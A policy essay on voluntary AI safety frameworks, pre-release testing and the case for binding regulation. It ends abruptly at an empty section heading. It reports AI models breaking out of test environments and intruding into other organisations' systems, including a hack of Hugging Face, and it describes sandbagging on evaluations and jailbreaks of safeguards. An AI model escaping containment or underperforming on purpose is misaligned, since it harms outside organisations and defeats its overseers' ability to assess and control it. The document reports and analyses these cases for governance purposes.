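# Voluntary AI safety frameworks and pre-release testing as a substitute for binding regulation

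## How AI safety came to rest on principles, pledges and tests

Voluntary AI safety frameworks are policies that AI companies write for themselves. They describe how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and what it will do about the results. Frontier developers, the companies at or near the current limit of what AI can do, run many of these tests before releasing a model to the public, which is called pre-release evaluation. The European Union has a binding AI Act, and some American states have passed their own laws. But the United States, home to most frontier developers, has no federal law that sets safety standards for these models, so safety there depends mostly on companies' promises and on tests they largely run themselves.

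Some people think promises and testing can substitute for law, at least until models become dangerous. Others want the promises first, as a trial run for a later statute, and still others think only a legal requirement backed by a penalty will work. Much of the disagreement is about two assumptions behind the words "until models become dangerous": that somebody will notice when that happens, and that a company will then keep its promise, even though keeping it will be much harder than making it was.

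### Principles and rules, voluntary and binding

People in this debate often treat two distinctions as one. The first is between principles and rules. A principle states an aim and leaves more to judgment, while a rule names an act specific enough that an outsider can check whether it happened. The second is between voluntary commitments and binding standards. No law obliges a company to make or keep a voluntary commitment, whereas a legislature or regulator sets a binding standard, with a penalty for breaking it.

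Both voluntary and binding rules can be vague or exact. The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Nobody has to sign this principle, and two honest signatories could disagree about what counts as cutting a corner. Other voluntary rules are exact. In December 2026 six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Whether they kept their word depends only on whether they hired one by then, but no law punishes them if they did not.

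Medicine has both binding principles and binding rules. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares it at length with AI development. Doctors' duty to put their patients' interests first is a binding principle, because courts and medical boards enforce it even though no list of acts covers everything it requires. The requirement to hold a licence is a binding rule, because a doctor either has one or does not.

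Making a promise more specific does not by itself make it enforceable, and laws can be vague too. Between 2017 and 2026, promises about AI safety became much more specific, but their legal force hardly changed.

### The ethics codes and the comparison with medicine

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, coordinated the 2017 conference that produced the 23 Asilomar principles. They cover research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues, and more than 5,700 people have signed them. Some are closely related to the present debate. Under principle 21, developers should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, and under principle 22, systems that improve or copy themselves should face "strict safety and control measures". The principles don't specify what counts as strict, who would check, or what a careful team should do when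 a rival ignores them.

Many similar documents followed. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 survey of ethics guidelines worldwide by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, found 84 of them, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The three researchers sorted the contents under eleven headings. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five each appeared in more than half: transparency (73 of the 84), justice and fairness (68), avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

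The guidelines differed on what their shared principles meant. Transparency, the most popular principle, could mean publishing source code, explaining how a company used data, admitting a system's limits or disclosing investments in AI. Interpretations also varied by who wrote the guidelines. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and nonprofits were the main supporters of audits, which might have let outsiders look inside, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

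Many of the codes had settled on principles that resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Some people found this reassuring, since such principles have worked in medicine. Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that they work there because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

Medicine has a common aim backed by fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Doctor and patient both want the patient to get well, and the law holds the doctor to that aim. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their managers and staff owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a professional history that has produced norms of good conduct. The American Medical Association first published its code in 1847 and has revised it ever since, and the profession rewrote its research ethics after the Nazi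 experiments and again after the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history.

Medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals use ethics committees, accreditation and decided cases to work out what "do no harm" means on a given ward. Medicine also has legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor faces malpractice suits and can lose the right to practise, whereas someone expelled from a computing society may go on working as before.

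The most empirical part of Mittelstadt's argument cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where an organisation had built them into its culture and actively enforced them. The finding is about how people behave at work, so it applies to company pledges only by analogy. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a signed pledge to change conduct. The history of medicine can be read more favourably to codes. Medicine had written principles long before it had modern research regulation, and reformers could point to those principles when scandals came. Mittelstadt's own proposals included independent auditing, binding accountability structures and licences for developers of high-risk systems.

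Later steps in AI supplied a fair part of the missing methods, in the form of tests, danger thresholds and written frameworks. Norms have also begun to form, partly because each new pledge builds on the last and partly because AI has begun to have its own scandals. Auditors and board committees provide only an outline of accountability, because no sanctions back them. None of the pledges gave developers a fiduciary duty to the public.

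### From the White House to Seoul

By 2023 the obvious weakness of the ethics codes was that they asked nothing in particular of anyone in particular. In July of that year the Biden administration obtained promises from seven named companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight commitments, which come in brief to these:

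1. Test models for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society, using both staff and outsiders who try to make the model misbehave ("red-teaming").
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and other companies.
3. Guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against thieves and disloyal insiders.
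4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop ways for people to tell when sound or images come from AI.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how safe they are.
7. Do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Put AI to work on great problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students and workers to benefit from it.

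The commitments went much further towards rules than Asilomar had, above all by including a promise to test, but many of their terms were loose. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, so the pledge could apply to newcomers that were unlikely to overtake the leaders. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and nobody was responsible for checking the others. Wang and colleagues later scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments, and the average was 53%.

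The commitments were also meant to be temporary. Their official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), calls them "an important first step", and the companies intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. Some of that regulation came in an executive order on AI safety, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments.

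The White House list was an American arrangement, and other governments had not yet agreed on what the danger was. In November 2023, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a joint declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that the companies building them have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them. The Bletchley Declaration is again a set of principles, this time signed by governments, and it sets no limits that models must not cross.

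A company could red-team a model, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway without breaking any of the White House's eight commitments. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which addressed this gap. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, they agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and use safeguards to keep risks within those thresholds. If they could not reduce a risk enough, they would potentially halt development or deployment.

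To put this into practice, each company had to write a safety framework like the one Anthropic already had, which it called a responsible scaling policy. These frameworks came closer than earlier voluntary measures to answering Mittelstadt's complaint about missing methods, because a threshold turns "avoid harm" into something a test might check. But the governments had in effect asked the companies to write the rules, and each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and judged its own results.

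The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that argues for binding law, objected that companies could violate such policies "without serious repercussions" and that the profit motive would gradually weaken them. In a comment under the newsletter, a reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries argued that breaking a public promise does have consequences. The company looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and it may face claims that it deceived customers or misled shareholders. Both points seem right, but the legal risk comes from laws against deception, so it is far greater for a company that advertises a safeguard it has quietly dropped than for one that openly rewrites its framework.

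### The American review scheme of 2026

After the Seoul summit, the companies still assessed their own models, except where they had agreed to let a government examine them. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology access to their major new models before and after release. The second Trump administration at first moved away from this approach, spending its first year dismantling its predecessor's safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

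The White House changed course because new models were getting better at finding flaws in software. By May 2026 it was negotiating with the leading companies, which hoped to avoid harsher measures. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409.

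Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model under development falls in that class. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. An earlier version had a 90-day window, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

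The order's section on frontier models uses the permissive "may" throughout, and one clause says the section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, lists possible gaps in this approach: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risk. A further gap is that the tests concern only cyber abilities, so a model with dangerous capabilities in biology but no special hacking ability would not qualify.

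In August the White House reviewed a draft of the detailed framework with the companies and decided not to publish it. The word "baffling" in the title of Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary. The combination is odd, because keeping the framework secret removes the advantage of an exact promise over a vague one, which is that outsiders can see whether a company kept it.

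The government could restrict models under existing powers, without a new AI law. In June it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini describes as effectively taking them off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. Other developers deciding that summer whether to volunteer a model for review almost certainly knew about the controls, and OpenAI and Google both gave the government early access to new models in July.

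### The accord of September 2026

A review before release is of little use if the harm occurs earlier, as it did in the summer of 2026 during AI companies' own testing, which was supposed to make the models safe. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

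The official response came on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is simply the administration's new official term for AI, which the president ordered federal agencies to adopt on the same day.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The text fills about a page. Under it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

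- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them.

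The mention of training addresses the events of the summer, and the auditor addresses the old complaint that companies assess their own work, though how much such an auditor can achieve is a separate question. The accord creates no penalty, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The article calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The president described the commitments as "morally binding", but they are legally voluntary.

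The accord's supporters disagreed about whether it was a substitute for regulation or a first step towards it. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, treated the matter as more or less settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The president compared the page to a constitution and praised the industry's "self-policing".

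It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the president's AI task force added them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan, who lists SpaceX where the September reports had xAI, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore fully meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit had been done.

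News reports of the deadlines show how easily precise commitments can be mistaken for binding ones. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the original story, which calls the accord "nonbinding". The dates turned part of a loosely worded pledge into something close to a set of rules, but the pledge is still voluntary.

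In Britain that same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements that the Ditchley Foundation drafted after King Charles III invited the industry to talks in Scotland. The signatories promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. LaCasse found it unclear whether any of the principles bind them.

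## How a company safety framework works

Safety frameworks are much more detailed than the pledges, because a company's staff must use them when deciding whether to release a model. The White House accord fills about a page, whereas the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic run to about twenty pages each. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By March 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

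The central idea is an if-then commitment, in which the company promises that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, specified safeguards will be in place before work continues. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can all accept such a promise, because the company loses little more than the cost of testing if the ability never appears, and has already said what it will do if it does.

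*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes two main arguments a company can make for releasing a model. The first is that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which the company supports with tests of the model's abilities. For a more capable model, the company has to argue instead that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the first argument no longer holds and the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI was still relying on the first argument in April 2025, when it wrote that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy.

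### Setting a threshold for biological weapons

Biological weapons are a good example because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered them in their early frameworks, as an older comparison by METR shows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, describes the steps most fully.

OpenAI starts with the harm. It calls a harm severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It then decides which abilities to track closely, using five conditions:

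- There is a plausible path from the AI's ability to the harm.
- Somebody can build tests that closely track the ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- Nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could put it right afterwards.

Three areas meet all five conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The condition about tests can exclude a serious danger because it is hard to measure. OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons on a secondary list, partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information.

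The company then describes who might cause the harm and how AI would help them. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. The High level concerns "novices", people with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical agent. A model reaches High if it gives them "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which means help they could not have got from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI expects such a model would make terrorist attacks more likely and more frequent.

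The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with those already on the market, every new model might look only slightly more helpful than the last, and none would ever cross the threshold.

A model reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent, comparable to the worst on the American government's list of bioterrorism threats, or if it could, once connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI thinks a new agent this dangerous could kill millions of people.

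### Testing the model and reading the result

To judge whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, OpenAI tests it for the knowledge and skills the novice would need, since no company can ask novices to make one. The questions cover five stages: having the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent in quantity, preparing it for use and releasing it. Experts in the field wrote the tests, which include working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. OpenAI also checks whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order ingredients online.

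Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It decides in advance what score on each test would suggest the model has reached a threshold. It can follow these tests with slower work it calls "deep dives", in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, outside organisations run their own tests, or researchers study how much the model helps people in a real laboratory.

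OpenAI tests a different version of the model from the one the public will use. Ordinary models refuse many dangerous questions, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model can do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because somebody may later find a better way to draw them out. It also has to allow for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. If the company cannot prevent this, it is supposed to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do.

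If a new model passes the score that OpenAI set in advance for the laboratory questions, OpenAI does not automatically treat it as High. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers the scores together with other evidence, such as doubts about the tests. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

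### Choosing safeguards and approving release

If the group finds that the model has reached the High level in biology, OpenAI must have strong security during development to prevent theft of the weights, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. For the safeguards, OpenAI first lists the ways somebody could use this particular product to cause biological harm, and it must answer each one with at least one of three claims.

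The first claim is that users cannot get the dangerous help. OpenAI might train the model to refuse, or remove dangerous knowledge from it, and then pay people to try to get round these defences (a successful attempt is a "jailbreak"). OpenAI can also claim that it would catch misuse in time. This requires software that detects dangerous requests, staff who investigate the alarms, and evidence that the two together work fast enough. Or it can claim that the people with access are trustworthy because it has checked who they are. For example, it might give a university laboratory help with a virus that it would refuse to an anonymous user.

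Each claim needs its own evidence. For jailbreaks, OpenAI might measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs. For monitoring, it might measure how many dangerous requests the software misses and how quickly the company fixes a known gap. OpenAI used to rerun the ability tests with the model's safeguards on, but it now calls that approach flawed. A model could pass such a test by refusing to answer its plainly worded questions and still be jailbroken by someone who spent a week looking for a trick.

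The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If they do, it recommends release; otherwise, it can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards, or a more limited release. Under the framework, the group should also keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

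The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process and can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

For a major release, OpenAI then publishes what it tested, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, it also describes the safeguards. Much of this appears in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI may summarise or leave out material to protect its intellectual property or public safety, so an outsider might learn that the biological safeguards passed their tests but be unable to repeat them.

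### How the three companies' designs differ

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Most of the changes since version 3.3 of May 2026 concern the company's risk reports, and one redefines the threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has two biological thresholds. The lower one concerns known kinds of weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. For models above that threshold, Anthropic promises to keep or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. They include separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous material, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft.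 In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the plan for these protections as a series of layers, each meant to catch misuse that got past the one before.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead.

Anthropic differs most from OpenAI in that it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For new biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal it. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to share advice about the most worrying threats with policymakers. This is much less than it recommends, and Anthropic says it cannot promise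 to meet the industry-wide standards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and some internal ones, with an overall judgment of whether the benefits justify the risks. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it analyses that model separately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide how to act on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily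 on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published shortly before the Seoul summit, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company does nothing to reduce it. In the September 2025 version, the biological level covers models that would help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm. The company runs "early warning" tests with an alert threshold below the critical level, so that it has time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches that level.

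OpenAI is still changing its framework. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would extend the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. It was still working on a framework to turn its new practices into policy when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. In November it described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in the article *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is not a new version of the framework. The April 2025 text therefore appears to be the latest full version.

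OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* is separate from its similarly named *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it announced the newer document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said that some of its practices went beyond the law.

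### Where the company keeps discretion

People at the company make a judgment at nearly every step of applying an if-then commitment. The five most important judgments are where to set the threshold, which tests to use, what counts as sufficient, whether to release, and when to change the framework.

Neither OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" assistance nor Anthropic's of "significantly help" is defined by a number, so two careful experts could disagree about whether a model meets it. A company can also change its threshold. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the higher biological threshold at a model that could significantly help teams with moderate resources and expert support to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic replaced this with the test about leading specialists and lowered the required harm to a level comparable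 to COVID-19 or worse. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

It is hard to say whether this made the threshold stricter. A model that could fully replace a specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold and might not have crossed the old one. The new threshold would also exclude a model that gave an expert team a lot of help without replacing anyone, which the old one might have included. The change may well have been an improvement, but the company was changing a rule that applied to itself.

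**The choice of test.** Anthropic at first specified its tests in advance. In October 2024 it began instead to require an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, supported by whatever tests seemed best at the time. It had sensible reasons, since fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise an alarm too early, and its most accurate tests kept changing. But a fixed test has the advantage that nobody can choose it after seeing the result. OpenAI keeps some of that advantage by setting its warning scores in advance, although it does not publish them in its framework and its Safety Advisory Group does not have to follow them.

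OpenAI announced the current version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The new version lists more kinds of safeguard and more ways to check them. But the blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards did not state any level of assurance, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair. If skilled testers found one working jailbreak after several hundred hours, the Safety Advisory Group would have to take this into account, but the framework contains no figure that would settle whether the safeguard has passed.

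OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and can make the final decision without waiting for their advice. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, which is a somewhat stronger internal check. Neither framework gives anyone outside the company a vote. Both companies have boards that could intervene, and both let staff report suspected breaches of the policy.

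Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents, and each can amend its own. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Its board must approve each change after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text with a list of differences. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group.

Companies can tighten or loosen their frameworks by amending them. In April 2026 Anthropic tightened its policy by giving its trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In 2024 it had reported finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its staff to rush. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that other policies dealt with it better and that it did not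 fit the definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing and pointed out that the first version had included a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

One reason to leave companies this much room is that the science of testing is young, and a company that had to follow its 2023 rules exactly would now be running poor tests. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in its framework that it will not follow. Critics would worry less about flexible wording if someone outside the company applied it, as courts do with a doctor's duties, but current frameworks mostly leave both the wording and the judging to the company.

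### Checks at release and checks during development

Frameworks also differ in when the company has to stop and check its safeguards. At OpenAI's High level, most of the biological safeguards have to be ready by the time the model is released. At the Critical level, they have to be in place during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and its framework requires it to halt further development until it has.

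A check at release makes sense if the danger comes from customers. A terrorist cannot ask a model for help before he has access to it, so OpenAI can finish training the model, take its time testing it, and add safeguards before anyone outside the company uses it. If the safeguards fail, OpenAI can also withhold the model.

But some dangers arise before release. A thief who stole an unreleased model's weights would have a copy without any of the monitoring that protects the public version. An employee might misuse a model that has fewer restrictions inside the company. A capable model can also do harm by itself during training or testing, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. It can do the same during internal deployment, when a company's staff use a model for their own work, sometimes without releasing it.

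Checks during development are harder because a company does not know exactly what a model will be able to do until it has trained it, so it has to choose when to test unfinished versions. Stopping is also more expensive, because expensive computers may stand idle and the company has no product to sell yet. The safeguards also use computing power for as long as they run. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring models during training and testing needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

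Anthropic's current policy relies more on disclosure at this stage. If the company finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff can keep using the model in the meantime, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause if safety called for one.

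OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the update did not come in time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. The company therefore had to decide which safeguards were good enough for a Critical model while it was already building one.

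## The view that voluntary commitments are enough

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that nobody is better placed than the company building a dangerous model to decide which safeguards are good enough. Critics object to letting the company decide this for itself. The most influential supporters are President Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defend parts of the argument.

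Supporters of this view disagree about how long voluntary commitments will be enough. Jensen Huang has come closest to saying they always will be. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he told a software conference in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). But in June he had told the Associated Press that AI needed government regulation and safety standards. Two days after the conference, he said lawmakers should regulate products built on AI, not the technology itself, and add new laws to the existing ones when needed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*).

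Others want to wait for evidence. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, published by Cato, Frazier (2026) would limit new governance to clear market failures affecting AI adoption and research, and to cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important work. The administration is in between. The White House accord leaves room for later laws, but the president still opposes federal legislation, as Duball notes.

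The two positions need different evidence. Anyone who thinks voluntary commitments will always be enough has to show that companies, markets and existing laws can cope with every future model, while someone who would wait to legislate only has to show that danger will become visible while there is still time to pass a law.

### What companies know about their models

President Trump told reporters in September that it would be very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) likewise writes that the government lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone. But she thinks companies put profit before safety, so instead of letting them regulate themselves, she would license individual AI engineers, much as states license doctors.

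Huang thinks the market gives companies a reason to act on the dangers they know about. He calls safety an engineering problem, not a legal one, and expects customers to punish companies that sell unsafe products, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Закони не потрібні* ("Laws are not needed", 2026). He says a company that is unsure about a product should hold it back, as it would an omelette, a car or an aircraft engine that was not ready. The aircraft engine fits this argument poorly, because American regulators have to certify one before an airline can use it.

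The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for both parts of this argument. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. So some staff knew about the danger, but those in charge did not act on it. Market pressure could do little either, because the harm happened during testing, before customers had a product to reject.

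Supporters can fairly reply that an official in Washington would probably have known even less. The accord's internal monitoring teams and board committees are also supposed to bring such warnings to people who can act on them. Huang goes further and says that AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems*, 2026), but under a voluntary system each lab would have to make that judgment about itself.

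Governments know more than companies about some risks. For example, they hold the classified information needed to study nuclear risks. Companies' greater knowledge in other areas is a good reason to have them run most of the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Rules written too early

Lee (2026) reports in *Huang and Khanna* that Huang warned against "premature regulation" at Stanford in April 2026. Methods for testing and controlling AI change every few months, while a statute may stay the same for decades. A law written now could therefore make companies spend money on tests that no longer work when it would be better spent on new ones. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic gave up specifying its tests in advance after about a year, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had helped make an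 earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford gives a fuller version of the argument, although he thinks stronger measures will soon be necessary. His example of a well-meant law that went wrong is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews of projects. He says full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. He also argues that strict standards have delayed driverless cars that are probably already safer than human drivers. If companies try a practice voluntarily first, lawmakers can see whether it works.

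But a law could require a company to show that a model's risks are acceptably low without naming a particular test, so the company could use whatever methods are best at the time. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who debated Huang at Stanford, argued that well-crafted rules could raise the standard of American AI without stifling it.

Officials have to interpret flexible laws, and may do so badly or for political reasons. In a related argument for Cato, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) says there are few clear limits on the government's power to punish AI companies, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. The White House has also appealed to free speech. In June it said that overseeing all new models would be "government overreach", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites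 vetting of top AI models*.

This is a serious worry, but it applies at least as much to the voluntary system. No AI law set out when the government could impose its June export controls on Anthropic's models. Huang himself said that officials should be very specific about a risk before imposing such controls. A carefully written statute could limit officials as well as companies.

### Who can afford to comply

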